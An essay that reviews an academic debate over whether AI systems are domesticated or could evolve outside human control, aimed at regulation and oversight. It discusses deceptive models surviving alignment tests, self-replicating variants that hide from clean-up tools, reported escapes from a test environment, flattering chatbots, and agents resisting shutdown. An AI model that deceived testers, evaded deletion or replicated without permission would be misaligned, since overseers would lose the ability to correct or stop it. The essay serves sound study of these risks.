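The chess example shows that ability in one task need not bring a drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so greater skill gives it no new way to mislead the person testing it. A general agent that understands people and computers better may well have new ways to mislead its testers. The relevant correlation is between ability and controllability in general agents, and nobody has measured it across generations.

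Breeders can also select directly for controllability, as dog breeders did for obedience. Boudry thinks developers already do this when they retrain models that behave deceptively. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has driven companies to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score higher on alignment tests.

Selecting AI systems for higher test scores helps only if the tests measure the right things. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) modelled populations of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a true value, which is its actual effect. Repeated testing could cause deceptive beliefs to take over. A simulation can't show how often this happens in real models, but it shows that selection by people who want good results can still produce bad ones.

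The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people wrote the benchmarks that determine which agents become parents, and he is right by the definition both sides use.

### Many breeders with different aims

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to the journal that had published the April paper, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July. Part of the dispute concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. The three researchers had argued that the domestication account assumes centralised control. With open models, thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors decide what to copy. A company may select for docility, but a platform that adopts its model may select for holding people's attention, and a criminal may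 select for evading filters.

Boudry answers that selection by many separate people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and most dog breeds without a central programme. They often chose without thinking about the long-term effect, and dogs became more varied as a result. He therefore expects that a variety of breeders will make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. He compares the harmful AI that some breeders might produce to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, because in both cases the harm comes from people pursuing profit and not from blind evolution.

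That fairly describes who is responsible, but it doesn't settle what will evolve. Different breeders produce different types only if they want different things. If nearly all of them want an agent that earns more, their separate choices may push the population in one direction, even towards traits that none of them would choose for the whole population. Selfish attitudes spread this way through the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, and Pilgrim and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in a market where no rule favoured wrong answers.

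*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists selection pressures among seven factors that could make systems of many agents dangerous. The term covers both pressures that people create and those that arise on their own. The difference may not matter much to someone affected by the result, but it matters for regulation, because a government can fine people who breed agents or change what is profitable.

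### Failures too rare to find

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. People can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose an agent causes a serious failure once in every million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If people use the agent for a billion tasks, it will fail about 1,000 times. The breeder cannot select against the flaw, because agents with and without it almost always get the same score. The flaw's spread then depends on chance and on any useful traits that accompany it.

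In *What Does AI Want*, Boudry concedes the risk but denies that it is new. Breeders chose dogs by their appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. His paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

Comparing AI agents to potatoes understates the problem. A farmer who grows a poisonous variety can stop after the first illness, with most of the world's potatoes unaffected. Developers can install millions of identical copies of an agent within days, so a hidden flaw may be in all of them before anyone notices it. This argument is about the limits of testing and doesn't imply that the agent is selfish, since a rare failure might be an ordinary mistake.

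### Control that almost works

Imperfect control can itself cause selection, because any attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing will favour variants that get around it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and compares this to the sorcerer's apprentice taking an axe to enchanted brooms, where every blow would select for brooms that are harder to destroy.

Selection can act very fast. Suppose a million programs are spreading without permission and 100 of them have a heritable trait that hides them from a clean-up tool. Each clean-up destroys 99% of the ordinary programs but only 10% of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. Each clean-up therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the hidden type by 90. Its share rises from 0.01% to about 0.9% after one clean-up, 45% after two and 99% after three. A weaker tool that destroyed only half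 the ordinary programs would multiply the odds by 1.8, so resistance would spread far more slowly, though the tool would also do much less good.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers therefore want centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". But incomplete control can still succeed if it comes early. Among 1,000 programs with the same proportion of hidden ones, the chance that even one is hidden is only about 10%, so there would probably be no resistant variant for a quick clean-up to favour.

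Boudry expects feral AI to appear, by accident or through malice, and thinks people could live with it. He compares it to computer viruses. Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades, and some viruses alter their own code, but defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer. He would use well-aligned AI to hunt feral AI.

His earlier paper with Friederich weakens this comparison. It lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they reproduce without any source of mutations. People write nearly all the improvements to viruses. The history of computer viruses is therefore evidence about contests between programmers and gives little idea of how hard it would be to fight software that produced its own useful variations.

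Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason, visible in Tierra, is that parasites decline when they run short of hosts. This would restrain AI that needed people to maintain power stations and computers, but an AI that competed with people for the same resources would not have to keep them alive. Boudry recognises a related exception, which is that human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction. He replies that those animals had no equally intelligent defenders, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. His optimism therefore requires domesticated systems to stay at least roughly as capable as feral ones, and to stay on people's side.

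The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been domesticated. In July the three researchers explained that they had instead meant that people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have regulated them beforehand. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. His objection about the virus's long evolution is weaker for software, because generations of programs can be very short and an AI system may begin with abilities people have already given it.

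### Two meanings of "selfish"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "selfish" both for an effect on reproduction and for a motive. Hendrycks means the effect. He calls an agent selfish when it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish in the same way.

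This definition of "selfish" is so broad that it is easy to show that selection favours selfish AI. It covers any product that replaces another, including a better web browser. That an AI is selfish in this sense is not evidence that it would resist being switched off.

Boudry and Friederich call an agent selfish only if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. They joke that the genes of cocker spaniels could be described as manipulating people with floppy ears and soft fur. People's taste in dogs already explains the ears, though the description is not false. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly ask whether growers who bred cannabis for a stronger drug were controlling the plant or being controlled by it. Boudry considers this a familiar problem of addiction.

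Traits that spread because people like them can be harmful, as addictiveness is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that nothing in AI's development would give it a desire for control. People select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter. A chatbot can gain users by agreeing with them even if it has no interest in its own survival. But the paper also links chatbots that encourage unhealthy beliefs to cases of psychosis and suicide.

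Boudry goes further and denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes become more common if the markings work. A successful lie, he argues, does not help a deployed language model spread. The model is merely continuing a story in the style of the people who wrote its training text.

This conflicts with his earlier point that companies retrain deceptive models and select against deception in later releases. If they do, deception affects which traits later models have. Deception that a company notices becomes rarer, but unnoticed deception that makes a model seem more useful could become more common, as in Harris's model. The deployed copy gains nothing from this, just as a moth gains nothing when its genes spread after its death. This doesn't show that such selection is strong in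 practice. Boudry rightly asks for evidence that deceptive lineages have outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and nobody in the exchange provides any.

A selfish motive could also arise without selection among AI systems. Some researchers expect almost any goal to give an agent a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot achieve the goal otherwise. Boudry finds this argument, known as instrumental convergence, weak and speculative. Training text is another possible source. *Instrumental succession* compares a language model's initial training to the inheritance of acquired traits, since common patterns in human communication become part of the model. A model might therefore pick up some of the self-protective behaviour that natural selection produced in people. Boudry would call this imitation, but an agent that imitates self-protection well enough could still be difficult to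 switch off.

He and Friederich treat deceptive AI as a separate problem unless selfishness builds up over generations. They argue that an agent that fakes docility to survive selection must already care about surviving, so selection cannot explain where its selfishness came from. The July reply suggests the order could be reversed. An agent that learned to deceive during training could use this to gain influence over people, then gain the ability to replicate with variation. Selection would begin only after that, and could strengthen an existing tendency.

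Ramsey and Tao (2026) deny that selfishness is the source of the danger from evolving AI. The cases above partly support them. A military system can be obedient and lethal, and a replicator that uses up computing power does the same damage whether or not it has a motive to survive. But an agent with a stable motive to survive would probably be harder to stop because, unlike the liver fluke, it could anticipate attempts to shut it down and prepare for them.

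### Who should control copying?

The July reply appeals to the 1992 Rio Declaration's precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people have used the principle to block technologies whose benefits outweighed their risks, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most direct measure but disagree about how urgent it is.

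*Evolvable AI* proposes restricting replication, treating variants of models as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Hendrycks suggests designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Some of these proposals are harder than others to reconcile with how people share AI now. A central authority can refuse permission for new copies on large cloud services, but once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can reliably recall them. Controlling replication completely would probably require limiting which models developers can publish.

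Rana and Singh point out that regulators first have to know which systems need such controls. They propose assessing five properties of a system as a whole:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or other parts persist and pass to later versions;
- what produces variation;
- what creates selection, such as rewards, popularity or success at evading control;
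- what the system can reach, including the web, cloud computers and robots.

In Continual Harness, a 2026 system, an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. The agent changes without replicating, so it would meet only some of the five criteria.

Their proposal also includes several fixed rules. Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of descent for prompts, tools, model merges and settings. Agents could not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to show in advance that they could shut the agent down in unfamiliar conditions.

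Lineage records look particularly valuable, since nobody could apply the Price equation to real agents without them. Rana and Singh also call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers. Nearly every commercial agent already has some variation, heredity and selection, so unsupervised replication is the first test that many systems would fail. Lineage records would also come from developers who follow the rules, but feral AI may be most likely to come from someone who doesn't.

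Epidemiologists use the average number of new infections that each infection causes. The equivalent for AI, which could serve as one threshold, is the average number of further unauthorised copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. If this number is 0.8, one escaped copy leads to four more on average before the line dies out. If it is 0.2, one escaped copy leads to an average of a quarter of a copy. Above 1, the population can grow without limit. If each new copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being a variant that evades deletion, reducing the number from 0.8 to 0.2 makes such a variant about 16 times less likely to appear. Partial control is therefore worth having, provided that it keeps the number well below 1.

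### How to recognise open evolution

Even if a model can copy itself, AI is evolving outside the lab only if the copies also meet Lewontin's conditions. Commenters on Boudry's July essay said that OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Such an escape would be a serious failure of control, but it would count as evolution only if the models left descendants with inherited differences.

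Records of who approved each copy would help to separate the two scenarios, though approval does not always mean control. If an agent persuades its user to install more copies, the user makes every decision, but the agent's influence still determines how far it spreads. Boudry and Friederich allow for such intermediate cases, noting that people often regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates.

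An experiment could measure control more directly by changing what is selected for and checking whether the population follows, as breeders can. If a company starts to penalise a trait and the trait becomes rarer in later generations, including in situations the company does not test, the company still controls that trait. If the trait keeps spreading because it helps agents obtain computing power or avoid deletion, something other than the company's choices has begun to select for it. As in the arithmetic market, a neutral control would help to separate selection from mutation bias.
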